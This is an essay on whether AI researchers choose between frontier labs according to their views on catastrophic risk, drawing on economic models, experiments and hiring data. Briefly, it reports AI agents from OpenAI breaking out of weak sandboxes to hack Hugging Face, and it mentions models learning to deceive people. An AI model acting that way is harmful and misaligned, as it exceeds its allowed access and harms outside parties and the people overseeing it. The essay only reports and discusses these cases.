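# How AI researchers sort between labs by their views on risk, and what this does to safety norms

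## The labs, the disagreement about risk, and what sorting means

A handful of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and their employees disagree about how dangerous those models will become. Some think advanced AI could well kill everyone, some think the idea is silly, and many are in between and would rather not give a number. Sorting occurs when these differences lead people to work at different companies. The idea had reached the business press by 2024, when, after several safety researchers had left OpenAI, Fortune (2024) suggested that a company's commitment to safety might help it attract staff, alongside pay and computing power. If so, sorting affects more than recruitment, because a company that loses its worried employees also loses people who might later have raised objections.

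### The labs and the people in them

Such a company is usually called a frontier lab, and five come up most often. OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Anthropic makes the Claude models. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, reportedly because they thought OpenAI was scaling up its technology too fast without enough safeguards (Fortune, 2025). Google DeepMind, which is part of the much larger Google, builds the Gemini models. Meta, which owns Facebook, trains models as well as running social networks. xAI, founded by Elon Musk, makes Grok.

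Capabilities staff at these labs do the work that makes models more able. Safety staff try to find, measure or reduce the dangers. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 set off a public argument about extinction, belonged to the capabilities staff and worked on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Rohin Shah, who heads the team for alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, is on the safety side. (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.)

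The line between safety and capabilities work is blurry in practice. Shah's manager, Anca Dragan, started as head of safety and now co-leads the later stage of Gemini's training. Shah told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that everyday alignment research looks very much like capabilities research. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if a lab's safety work can also make models more powerful, the lab will use it for that.

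Safety staff also have less formal power than outsiders tend to assume. Shah's team can't veto a launch. If Shah thinks something is wrong, the concern goes to Dragan, who can pass on a recommendation not to launch, and Google's chief executive can overrule it. Shah thinks this is healthy, and that a safety team that needed a veto would already be in serious conflict with its employer. But it means safety staff have to persuade people to get their way, so their influence depends a good deal on who else works at the lab.

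### How far apart the views are

A person's risk view is their estimate of how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. The estimate of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is about as low as anyone's in the field. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. When AI agents from OpenAI hacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, LeCun blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments in which labs test their models. On this view, better engineers would have prevented the incident.

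Shah is somewhere in the middle. Shah thinks the arguments that an AI system will come to seek power show that this is plausible, but not that it is likely. One reason is that a lab might accidentally reward a model for deceiving people on tasks that last a week or a month, but the model would then learn to cheat over that period, which is far from planning to take over the world. The deception might still carry over to longer plans, and Shah knows of no argument that rules this out, which Shah considers reason enough to spend a career on the problem.

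Lila Ibrahim, a senior executive at the same lab, told Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, that anything more exact than "not zero" would be a guess. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports two higher estimates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, gives a 10% to 20% chance of extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%.

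These numbers are hard to compare. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by well-known figures that run as high as 99.9%, and points out that many have no time frame and that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent loss of power or some wider catastrophe. Amodei's 25% covers outcomes that Hinton's figure leaves out, so the two may not disagree. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon claims that many executives and senior researchers word their fears mildly for the press and speak more openly in private. If that is true, public statements understate how worried these people are, probably by different amounts at different labs.

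Views on risk can also vary widely within a single lab. Shah said in 2023, in 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, that DeepMind was so big and its opinions so varied that its mood was hard to describe. Job titles are a poor guide to people's views on risk. Coxon built capabilities and came to fear them, while Shah runs a safety team and expects things will probably go all right.

### Why employees have leverage

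Researchers' views on risk matter to AI labs because the best researchers are very scarce. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) describes pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after, and quotes an OpenAI investor's view that chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep such people. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Researchers also say they helped push OpenAI towards working with state lawmakers. But OpenAI says the progress of its own technology drives its policy, and Curi notes that executives were adapting to public anger anyway, so it is unclear how much of the change the researchers caused.

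Researchers also move between labs. According to Fortune's 2025 figures, Meta kept 64% of its recent hires, and Anthropic, which had the highest rate, kept 80%. Coxon joined OpenAI in 2023, went to Anthropic in May 2026 and quit four months later.

Staff also know what their lab expects of its next model, while the public can only try models that have been released. Those expectations frightened Coxon, according to Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on *New York Magazine*'s interviews with eight former lab employees. The work had felt like any other mathematical research until Coxon looked at what the coming models would probably be able to do.

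### What counts as sorting

Under this definition, people with different risk views must end up at different employers, and their risk views must be the reason. A rough test for the second condition is to ask whether the same person, with the same skills, friends and job offers but a different risk view, would work somewhere else.

The trouble is that the first part is much easier to observe than the second. Imagine two labs of 60 people, each with 30 worried and 30 unworried employees. Some years later two thirds of lab A is worried and only one third of lab B. At least five different histories lead to that result:

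| What happened | Worried at lab A | Worried at lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting: 10 worried people move from B to A, and 10 unworried people from A to B, because of their risk views | 40 of 60 | 20 of 60 |
| Employer selection: both labs get the same mix of applicants; A hires 30 worried people and B hires 30 unworried ones | 60 of 90 | 30 of 90 |
| Changed minds: nobody moves; 10 people at A start to worry and 10 at B stop | 40 of 60 | 20 of 60 |
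| Unequal quitting: 15 unworried people leave A and 15 worried people leave B, none of them for another lab | 30 of 45 | 15 of 45 |
| Entry to the industry: A hires 30 people in a year when only the worried want to work in AI, and B hires 30 in a year when only the unworried do | 60 of 90 | 30 of 90 |

A survey taken at the end in the two labs would show the same proportions in every case. The numbers are invented, but something like each of the four look-alikes does seem to happen.

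Employers influence both who joins a lab and who stays. In October 2026, ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company had dismissed three people for a "breach of trust". The three had accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, OpenAI lost three critics who had not chosen to leave. In hiring, selection by the employer can be very hard to distinguish from sorting, since a worried applicant may choose a lab for its caution and be hired because of that worry.

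People also change their minds at their desks. Google DeepMind used to survey its researchers about risk and ask what had changed their views over time. With one exception, Shah recalls, everybody named some advance in capabilities, GPT-4 for instance. An advance that everyone can see should move opinion at every lab, so on its own it would not open a gap between them. Colleagues might. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about the main ideas of AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. So a new employee who hears these ideas every day at lunch may well grow more worried than the same person would have at a lab where nobody brings them up. (The link could also run the other way, because worried people have more reason to read about safety.)

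Quitting the field is harder to classify as sorting. Forlini cites a *Financial Times* report that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have sought counselling or taken time off because they fear their work could do serious harm. Someone who burns out from this fear and leaves the field has, in a way, left because of their view of risk, but they haven't chosen one lab over another. Still, if worried staff burn out and leave faster at one lab than at others, that lab's share of worried staff falls.

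Who joins a group can by itself shift the group's average view a long way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median estimate of the danger about ten times that of AI researchers in an earlier survey. It attributes the gap partly to self-selection and partly to differences in wording and date. Self-selection can also affect who joins and leaves labs. If worried people decide that no lab deserves their work, the staff of every lab will seem less worried than people outside, and the staff of the labs that hire most in those years will seem the least worried.

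### Three beliefs that come apart

People often resign from AI labs for reasons other than how dangerous they think AI is. According to Huxiu's retelling of *New York Magazine*'s interviews, the former employees knew about the risk before they joined, and some joined because of it. They later lost trust in the companies and the people who ran them. A few had other reasons. One objected to military work, and another thought that research on unemployment would go better outside a company.

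Researchers can disagree about at least three things: how large the risk is, whether their own employer handles it well, and whether their presence there does any good. They can hold almost any combination of views on these. Hubinger sees a large risk and says Anthropic has no plan yet for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), but thinks the company is "trying its best" and stays. Coxon also saw a large risk and left the same company. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Coxon's resignation post, which makes a different complaint about each lab. Coxon criticizes OpenAI's staff for their views on risk, saying they "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and Anthropic for its conduct, saying its staff understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first". So even a lab full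 of people worried about risk can seem reckless to one of them.

Anthropic has long presented itself as the lab most concerned with safety, but Shah trusts Google more than Anthropic or OpenAI to follow its published safety policies, because Google is so nervous about promising anything.

The belief people most often leave out is about their own usefulness. The post on the Effective Altruism Forum takes the danger very seriously but still advises engineers against joining a lab, since one more researcher would not improve the odds by much. *Ten people on the inside* is more hopeful. It considers what ten employees concerned about catastrophe could get done at a rushed and careless AI company. In *Does this imply that fewer safety people should quit leading labs*, a discussion of that scenario, one contributor argues that an extra worried person adds much less at Anthropic, where many colleagues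 would try to put sensible safety measures in place anyway.

People can choose jobs because of their views on AI risk without sorting the labs by those views. Suppose an engineer thinks AI is quite likely to kill most people, has an offer from every lab, and picks the least cautious one because an objector would change the most there. Without that view, the engineer would have gone elsewhere, but the choice makes the labs more mixed because the engineer's new colleagues don't share it. Testimony from many people who chose their job because of AI risk would therefore not be enough to show sorting. Worried people would also have to make similar choices. If half of them went to the lab they trusted most and half to the one they trusted least, their views would have decided every choice and left no difference between the two labs.

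Paul Christiano comes close to being a real example. In September 2026 Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee. The same week, he warned that if anyone builds superintelligence without better alignment, "most people could die". According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he joined to reduce the risks. The example is imperfect because a board member is not an ordinary employee, and Christiano may not think OpenAI is the least cautious lab. Still, his move goes against the expectation that the most worried people would avoid OpenAI.

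The larger claim about sorting combines four claims. First, researchers sort between labs by their views on risk. Second, this sorting concentrates caution in some labs. Third, that concentration weakens dissent in the others, because the people who would have objected now work elsewhere. Fourth, the industry's safety norms change as a result. These norms are the practices that labs expect of themselves and one another, whether or not a law requires them. Each claim could be false even if the earlier ones are true. The number of worried researchers who sort might be too small to change how cautious any lab is. A lab might lose many of them but keep enough to sustain dissent, as OpenAI perhaps has, given how loudly its researchers were arguing with their executives in the autumn of 2026. The direction of the change in norms is also uncertain, because a lab full of cautious people might set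 an example that its rivals copy, or might leave those rivals with nobody inside who wants to copy it.

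## Why a view of risk might decide where someone works

Economists have long thought that people want extra pay, called a compensating wage differential, for work they dislike, including work they think is wrong. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that actors and opera singers earned so much partly because the public looked down on their trade. He expected that if opinion changed, more people would apply and the pay would fall. Similarly, a researcher who thinks AI might kill everyone may want more money to build it than one who thinks the idea is silly. A lab that seems careless would then have to pay worried people more or hire people who aren't worried.

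### How values could sort workers

Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, turn Smith's remark into a small model. A worker takes a job if the wage, minus effort and a moral cost, beats the alternative. The moral cost is the job's immorality, as people generally see it, multiplied by how much the worker minds doing immoral work. So jobs widely seen as immoral should pay more, and the people who mind least should end up doing them.

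An employer has to offer the extra pay only if it needs to hire people who mind. If enough good applicants don't, it can fill every post at the normal wage. Two labs could therefore pay the same even when researchers have sorted completely between them by their views on risk.

People also accept less money for work they like. Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, cites research showing that employers who cater to scientists' taste for doing science can pay them less. This is hard to see in ordinary pay data, because firms that let their staff do science may also hire better scientists, who cost more. Economists can see it by comparing several offers to the same person. When young biologists had more than one job offer, the employers that offered more science tended to offer less money. A safety researcher who took a pay cut for more freedom to study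 dangerous models would be making the same trade.

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models how hard people work once they are in a job. Workers in the model may care about their employer's mission, which can mean what the organisation does, how it does it or who runs it. The employer can't check effort directly, so it offers a bonus for success. A worker's effort equals the bonus plus the value the worker personally puts on success. Unless the worker has a very good alternative, the best bonus for the employer is half the gap between the value it puts on success and the value the worker puts on it.

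In this model, a worker's effort is the chance that the project succeeds. If success is worth 0.6 to the employer, a worker who shares the mission and values success at 0.2 gets a bonus of 0.2 and puts in effort of 0.4, while a worker who doesn't care about the mission gets a bonus of 0.3 and puts in effort of 0.3. The employer pays a smaller bonus to the worker who cares, and the project is more likely to succeed.

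Workers and employers both have a reason to look for a match in mission. If two workers each serve the mission the other prefers, everyone could do better if they swapped jobs, so the only stable arrangement is one in which people work for employers who share their mission. Besley and Ghatak also warn that good matching makes an organisation conservative, because staff who agree about the mission resist changes to it. When profit-seeking firms pay very well, employers with a mission have to raise their bonuses to keep people.

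The model assumes that everyone can see everyone else's type, but researchers can't tell from the outside how cautious a lab is. Some find out only by working there, as Coxon did in four months at Anthropic.

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider described a similar process in 1987 in his attraction-selection-attrition model. People apply to organisations whose staff seem like them, the organisations pick the applicants who fit, and those who turn out not to fit leave. Repeated over time, this makes the staff much alike.

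### One view of risk, two different choices

None of these theories has a place for disagreement about facts, which is what a risk view mostly is. A simple model can add one. Suppose a researcher compares jobs like this:

value of a job = pay + r × (a × impact − m × harm)

Here r is the researcher's risk view, from 0 to 1. Harm is how much the researcher thinks the employer adds to the danger, and impact is how much good the researcher thinks they could do there. The weight m is how much the researcher cares about not taking part in something harmful, and a is how much they care about doing good from inside. Pay is in thousands of dollars a year, and the weights convert harm and impact to the same units.

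There are three jobs. A less cautious lab pays 500, with a harm of 3 and an impact of 2, since a worried person would find more to fix there. A cautious lab pays 400, with a harm of 1 and an impact of 1. A job outside the labs pays 200, with no harm and an impact of 0.5. All of these numbers are invented. With m at 1,000 throughout, the jobs come out like this:

| Researcher | Less cautious lab | Cautious lab | Outside job | Choice |
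|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0, a = 500 | 500 | 400 | 200 | Less cautious lab |
| r = 0.1, a = 500 | 300 | 350 | 225 | Cautious lab |
| r = 0.5, a = 500 | −500 | 150 | 325 | Outside job |
| r = 0.1, a = 3,000 | 800 | 600 | 350 | Less cautious lab |

For the researcher with r = 0.1 and a = 500, the impact at the less cautious lab is worth 500 × 2 = 1,000 and the harm is 1,000 × 3 = 3,000, which leaves −2,000. A tenth of that is −200, so the job is worth 300. The same calculation gives 350 for the cautious lab, so the researcher goes there.

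The researcher in the last row sees the same risk as the one in the second row, but cares much more about doing good from inside and picks the other lab. With these numbers, more worry makes the less cautious lab look worse compared with the other two jobs when a is below 2,000, and better when a is above it. So knowing how dangerous somebody thinks AI is doesn't tell you where they will work.

In the example, when a is 500, people move from the less cautious lab to the cautious one if they put the risk at about 7%, and leave the labs altogether at about 27%. The cautious lab therefore gets the moderately worried people, and a survey of lab staff would miss the most worried, who don't work at any lab.

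The less cautious lab could win back the researcher in the second row with a raise of a little over $50,000, but the researcher in the third row would want a raise of more than $825,000.

Trust matters too, because harm is the researcher's own estimate. Suppose the researcher in the second row loses trust in the cautious lab and decides it does as much harm as its rival. Its harm rises from 1 to 3, and the value of the job there falls from 350 to 150. The researcher now prefers the less cautious lab, at 300, because it pays better, even though their view of the danger hasn't changed.

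The formula leaves out a lot, such as friends, cities, visas and whether the work is interesting. It also treats someone who sees no risk as caring only about money, which is unfair to people who object to, say, military work. Lamadon, Lise and colleagues (2025) found in Swedish employment records that workers differ a great deal in which firms they like, and that reasons other than pay account for a large part of the differences in wages. Workers do sort between firms by these preferences, but imperfectly. A view of risk would be one of many reasons to prefer a firm.

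### Refusing work that seems wrong

Experiments can measure how much people care about not taking part, compared with doing good from the inside. Schneider and colleagues ran two such experiments, and the second is very close to the choice that a worried AI researcher faces.

In the first experiment, 240 people in Zurich competed in small markets for a job advising a client outside the laboratory. The client had ten options. Nine earned the client a little money and added a child's malaria treatment to a UNICEF donation, while the tenth earned nothing and took a treatment away. In some markets the job was to recommend a good option, and in the others it was to recommend the bad one and tell the client that it would save the most children. Beforehand, everyone had played a dice game in which they could lie for money at a charity's expense, and 27.5% did.

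The liars and the others behaved alike when the job was honest. When it was dishonest, the liars asked for work 90.6% of the time and the others only 61.6%, and the liars were employed more often, by almost 27 percentage points. More than a fifth of the others did not offer to work in any of the 15 rounds, although they could have asked for up to 50 francs a round and honest work paid only about 3. Dishonest work paid 2.58 francs more on average, and this difference grew over the rounds. The two kinds of market differed only in the advice, so the dishonesty must have caused the difference in pay.

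But these people may have stayed away because the client got no bad advice if nobody took the job. The second experiment, with 354 people, removed this reason by having computer players take any jobs that the humans left. There were always four jobs, and each involved passing on a false statement about gun deaths among American children and moving donations from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby. A human who took one could also reduce the damage by paying 0.2 francs to move 0.4 francs instead of 0.6, which the computer players never did.

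Refusing the job prevented nothing, and a decent person in it could do some good, so someone who cared only about results should have taken it. People who had been honest in the dice game still asked for it less often than those who had lied (79.4% of the time, against 96.8%), and the liars were 21.5 percentage points more likely to be employed. Towards the end, the harmful job paid 1.59 times as much as a mirror-image job that helped the gun-safety charity. One participant left the session over moral concerns and gave up the earnings, knowing this would not change the donations.

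In the model's terms, m outweighed a for many of these people, even in a setting designed to favour a. The people who avoided the job were also the ones a charity would have wanted in it. Across the harmful and helpful jobs, the honest players chose the costly, kinder option 40% of the time, compared with 16% for the liars.

Surprisingly, people in the harmful job took the kinder option about twice as often as people in the helpful one (34% against 17%). Schneider and colleagues suggest that the higher wages made generosity easier to afford, or that people were making up for a job they felt bad about, but they don't claim to know. Either way, some people in a workplace that scrupulous people avoid may still try to limit the damage.

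The evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker but consistent with this. In Swiss data on tens of thousands of workers, an industry that people rated one standard deviation more immoral paid between 7.4% and 14.8% more, depending on which industries and raters Schneider and colleagues used. They controlled for age, experience, industry size and many other factors, but weapons firms and banks may differ from other employers in unmeasured ways. Days before the first experiment, its participants had also said how willing they were to work for various Swiss companies and industries. Those who later lied in the experiment were more willing to work for the ones that other people thought immoral.

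These results concern m, how much people mind doing harm. The participants had no reason to disagree about r, because they all knew that the advice was bad for the charity. At an AI lab, someone may be just as scrupulous as a colleague but sincerely think there is no danger. Sorting by risk view, if it happens, could therefore separate equally decent people who disagree about a fact, so these results don't show that careless labs attract bad people.

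Burbano tested whether people would accept less pay from an employer that does good. Posing as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for very small jobs, Burbano asked 434 American workers to name the lowest payment they would accept for a one-minute task, and told some of them about the company's gifts to charity. Those who heard about the gifts asked for about 12% less, though the difference was only marginally significant. The best-rated workers reacted much more strongly. Without the message they asked for about 7 cents more than everyone else, and with it they gave up most of that premium.

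The second experiment, on the freelancing site Elance, used a real start-up and a job worth around $100. Applicants who read that the company wanted to be socially responsible bid $73 on average, 44% less than the $131 the others bid for the same work. But there were only 79 applicants, and leaving out the most extreme bids cut the difference to about $30. The message also mentioned excellent customer service, which may explain part of the difference.

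In the first experiment, Burbano found more evidence that people accepted less pay for a selfish reason than because they liked the cause. Workers who took the donations as a sign that the employer was trustworthy asked for less, while those who said the programme made them feel good did not clearly do so. These are only correlations from a survey at the end of the job, but they suggest that a lab's reputation for safety could attract people who aren't worried about AI at all, because they expect a company that is careful about its effect on the world to treat its staff well too. However, Burbano (2019), in *Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good*, found that a message about charitable giving made online workers more willing to do extra work, and that the most public-spirited of them responded most.

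### Staying where you don't fit

People also decide whether to keep their jobs, and the best comparison for that decision comes from politics. Bermiss and McDonald (2018), in *Ideological Misfit?*, followed more than 40,000 investment professionals in American private equity for ten years. They inferred people's politics from their campaign donations and looked at what happened to those whose politics differed from their firm's.

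Conservatives in liberal firms were more likely to leave than the average employee, while liberals in conservative firms were less likely to. When members of either group did leave, they tended to move to firms closer to their own views, which is consistent with sorting.

The study is observational, so it can't show that politics caused the moves. Bermiss reports on the LSE business blog that, in later interviews, both groups described feeling isolated and unwelcome but responded differently. Some misfits stayed to change the workplace gradually. One vice president saw no better place to preach than among nonbelievers. According to Texas McCombs' *Political Misfits in the Workplace*, some also stayed because nobody else would voice their opinions if they left.

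Worried researchers may stay at a lab they think is careless, in which case the lab keeps its critics for longer than theories of fit would suggest. But disagreement can also drive people out. Fortune (2023) reports on a study of directors at S&P 500 companies, led by John Busenbark of Notre Dame, in which directors tended to quit if they didn't share a new chief executive's politics. This effect was much stronger than the tendency of like-minded directors to stay. If views on risk work this way, a lab that changes course will lose dissenters faster than it gains loyalty from everyone else.

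### When the employer does the choosing

*Politics at Work* (Colonnelli, Pinho Neto and Teso, 2022), the largest study of values and employment, attributes political sorting mainly to employers. It linked records for Brazil's entire formal private sector from 2002 to 2019 to the membership lists of political parties. Depending on the year, a party member was between 48% and 72% more likely to work for an owner from the same party than for an owner from a different one. The study found smaller effects for race and gender.

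Several results count against the idea that workers caused this political match by seeking out bosses they agreed with. When an owner switched parties, the firm suddenly hired more members of the new party and fewer of the old one, though the owner's friends and neighbours can't have changed that quickly. In an experiment, 150 owners rated made-up CVs, knowing they would be sent real candidates based on their ratings, and gave higher marks to people from their own party. In a survey, 29% of owners admitted considering an applicant's politics.

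The most telling evidence is that workers from the owner's party earned more than colleagues with no party, by 3.8% for managers and 1.5% for manual workers. If workers valued having a boss from their own party, they should have accepted lower wages for it, as the biologists who wanted to do science did.

The same check could be useful for studying AI labs. If worried researchers take a pay cut to join a cautious lab, that suggests they chose it for its caution. If the lab pays them extra, it may be seeking out worried researchers.

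A third possibility is that people change their minds about risk after they join a lab. *Selection or Socialization* (Hudson, 2025) distinguishes two ways a leader's politics could shape a top management team, through the choice of its members or through influence on the people already in it. Either could also lead a lab's staff to agree about risk.

Matching makes organisations better at what they do in Besley and Ghatak's model, but the evidence from politics is mixed. Colonnelli and colleagues found that Brazilian firms with more of the owner's fellow party members grew more slowly. *Political alignment in entrepreneurial teams*, which covers 1,125 American start-ups, reports that those with politically mixed founding teams were more likely to shut down. The results might differ because founders have to agree on nearly everything, whereas a factory manager's party has little to do with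 running a factory. Views on AI risk are closer to the founders' case, since they bear directly on what a lab should build and when it should stop.

### What carries over to AI labs

The most obvious difference is the amount of money at stake. Burbano's workers gave up a few cents or some tens of dollars, and the people in Zurich gave up a few francs. The most sought-after AI researchers can get packages worth hundreds of millions. If every salary in the invented example were ten times higher, with *a* still at 500 and *m* at 1,000, the less cautious lab would attract everyone with a risk view below two thirds, and nobody would take the outside job.

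That probably exaggerates the power of pay. Someone who already has ten million dollars may not care much about another half million, which in the model means larger values of a and m. In other industries, very well-paid people do seem to sort by their values. Private equity pays very well, yet people who fit poorly at their firms still moved to ones that suited them better. *The Political Polarization of Corporate America* reports that the top executives of S&P 1500 firms became more segregated by party between 2008 and 2020, partly through turnover and partly because executives of the same party increasingly worked in the same regions. *Forecasting in a Polarized World* finds that financial analysts also tend to work at brokerages where the other analysts share their politics. High pay therefore doesn't rule out sorting, though people may need stronger convictions to sort when pay is high.

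The small number of labs is a bigger problem for the theory. A private equity professional who dislikes one firm's politics can try many others, but a researcher who wants to train the most capable models has about five possible employers and may find all of them too careless. Often the only realistic alternative is to leave the field, which reduces the number of people in the industry who worry about risk without making any lab more cautious.

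Personal contacts also shape hiring in small fields. In Brazil, the political matching was strongest in small firms, among senior staff and in jobs that depend on relationships, where people tend to hire through acquaintances. AI researchers may well work with people who share their views on risk because a former colleague or a friend from university recommended them. The staff would then look sorted by their views on risk, even though a researcher with the same friends and a different view would have ended up at the same lab.

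Bermiss notes that political ideology is exceptionally stable, so a misfit usually remains one. Views on AI risk are less stable because they are estimates, which a new model can quickly change. A researcher who fits in perfectly when joining a lab might be badly out of place two years later, even if the lab hasn't changed. Colleagues also have more chance to persuade one another, so misfits at a lab may have less reason to leave than conservatives in a liberal investment firm.

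The refusals in Zurich may not carry over so easily to AI labs. A person in the gun-lobby job could save a charity at most a fraction of a franc each time. Someone might join a frontier lab in the hope of preventing a disaster, even with a strong dislike of taking part. The Zurich participants knew exactly how much good they could do by accepting the job, while a lab employee has to guess, with a large salary depending on the answer.

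## What job moves, surveys and open letters show

The most quoted evidence that researchers prefer some labs to others comes from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that uses software to track people's careers and publishes a yearly report on hiring. In May 2025, it reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way (SignalFire, 2025). Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic presents itself as the lab most concerned with safety, so people may have moved there because of their views on risk, but the ratios would look much the same if nobody had considered risk.

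### Who moved where

SignalFire also found that Anthropic still employed 80% of its new hires two years later, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. The data cover 2023 and 2024 and come from public LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and don't always keep up to date.

The 64% figure for Meta is weak evidence about AI researchers because it covers the whole company, including the people who sell advertising. LinkedIn doesn't list Meta's AI division separately. SignalFire left out xAI because the company was too new.

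DeepMind's figure may be a little too high. DeepMind reportedly holds some researchers to contracts that stop them from joining a rival for six to twelve months, while it keeps paying them (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). Someone waiting out those months could easily still list DeepMind on their profile.

A bigger gap is that SignalFire reports the ratios but not the number of moves behind them. A ratio of 11 to 1 could mean that 110 people moved from DeepMind to Anthropic and ten moved the other way, or that 11 did and one did. If it was 11 and one, two more moves from Anthropic to DeepMind would cut the ratio to less than 4 to 1.

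The next report, published in June (SignalFire, 2026), has no new figures on retention or moves between labs, but it does show what jobs lab staff do. Across six labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, 9.2% of staff worked in recruiting and human resources, 5.1% in finance and 2.3% in law, all higher than at the big technology firms. The shares in sales, marketing and design were similar to those firms'. The mix of jobs matters for retention because about 9% of engineers at large technology companies leave in a year, compared with about 13% of sales and design staff. A lab that hires many salespeople will probably see its overall retention fall, whatever its researchers think about AI.

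Official records are more reliable than LinkedIn. Economists have followed tens of thousands of AI researchers over two decades by matching their publications to US Census data on who works for whom. They found that industry pay rose far above university pay while researchers became concentrated in large, established firms. This is a kind of sorting, but the results cover only universities and types of firm, not who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic or what those people thought about risk.

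The prominent moves of summer 2026 went in different directions. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that Google lost two well-known researchers in the same month. John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry, went to Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer went to OpenAI. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines, a start-up she had helped found, saying that the role was hurting her health and that she wanted a more focused job. Within days, she was reported to be returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, which means using AI systems to build better ones. Many people who worry about AI risk consider that the most dangerous work in the field. Meta paid heavily for star researchers and then lost several of them, some to OpenAI. These are a few famous people with unusual offers, so their moves are weak evidence about everyone else, but they don't suggest a general move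 towards more cautious labs.

### How to get 6 to 1 without any preference

Suppose lab A has 3,000 staff and lab B has 1,000, and in a year 10% of A's staff and 5% of B's quit. Everyone who quits either lab has a 10% chance of joining the other. Of the 300 people who leave A, 30 go to B, and of the 50 who leave B, 5 go to A. Six times as many people move from A to B as from B to A, even though nobody who quits is any more drawn to B than to A.

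The ratio comes from two differences that multiply. A is three times as large and its staff quit twice as often. A third difference, in how many people each lab is hiring, can push it higher still:

| Situation | From A to B | From B to A | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both labs have 1,000 staff and 10% quit | 10 | 10 | 1 to 1 |
| A grows to 3,000 staff | 30 | 10 | 3 to 1 |
| Only 5% of B's staff now quit | 30 | 5 | 6 to 1 |
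| A has fewer vacancies, so only 5% of B's leavers get in | 30 | 2.5 | 12 to 1 |

The last row is already more lopsided than anything SignalFire found. (The half a person is an average over several years.)

Dividing the number of departures by each lab's size helps. In the 6 to 1 case, 1% of A's staff go to B each year and 0.5% of B's staff go to A, so the ratio per person is only 2 to 1. It isn't clear whether SignalFire adjusted for lab size. "8 times more likely" sounds like a comparison per person, but SignalFire explains the DeepMind ratio partly by the size of DeepMind's team, which makes sense only if it compared the total number of people who moved each way.

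SignalFire's retention figures allow a rough check. Over two years, 33% of new hires left OpenAI and 20% left Anthropic, so OpenAI's new hires were about 1.65 times as likely to leave. If the 8 to 1 ratio is per person, the difference in quitting rates explains a factor of 1.65 and leaves a factor of nearly 5 unexplained. If the ratio compares total numbers of people, and OpenAI was, say, three times Anthropic's size in those years, then size and quitting rates together explain a factor of about 5 and leave only 1.6 unexplained. The calculation is crude because the retention figures cover all recent hires, while the ratios cover engineers.

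Differences in how often people quit explain almost none of the imbalance in moves between DeepMind and Anthropic. New hires left DeepMind only 1.1 times as often as they left Anthropic, so if the imbalance is read as a per-person rate, a factor of about 10 remains unexplained. People at DeepMind mostly stayed, but those who moved between the two labs overwhelmingly went to Anthropic. Anthropic was the more attractive or more available destination, and a shared fear of AI is one of several possible reasons.

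### Other reasons to go to Anthropic

SignalFire's own explanations don't include safety. It mentions that Anthropic was a fashionable new company, that it gave researchers a lot of autonomy and flexible working, and that nobody had to become a manager to advance. It also mentions that software developers liked Claude, so engineers may have wanted to work on a product they already used. Nolan adds that Anthropic's models were then beating OpenAI's and Google's on important coding tests. Nolan also thinks that safety drew some top engineers, but the evidence is one well-known case, Jan Leike, who criticised OpenAI's priorities when he left.

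Pay is harder to assess, because labs compete on it both to recruit people and to keep them. According to Nolan, some of OpenAI's top researchers earned more than $10 million a year. OpenAI reportedly offered bonuses of over $2 million and $20 million or more in extra shares to stop people from joining a start-up founded by its former chief scientist. No one has published the offers these engineers accepted and refused, so it isn't known whether those who went to Anthropic took a pay cut.

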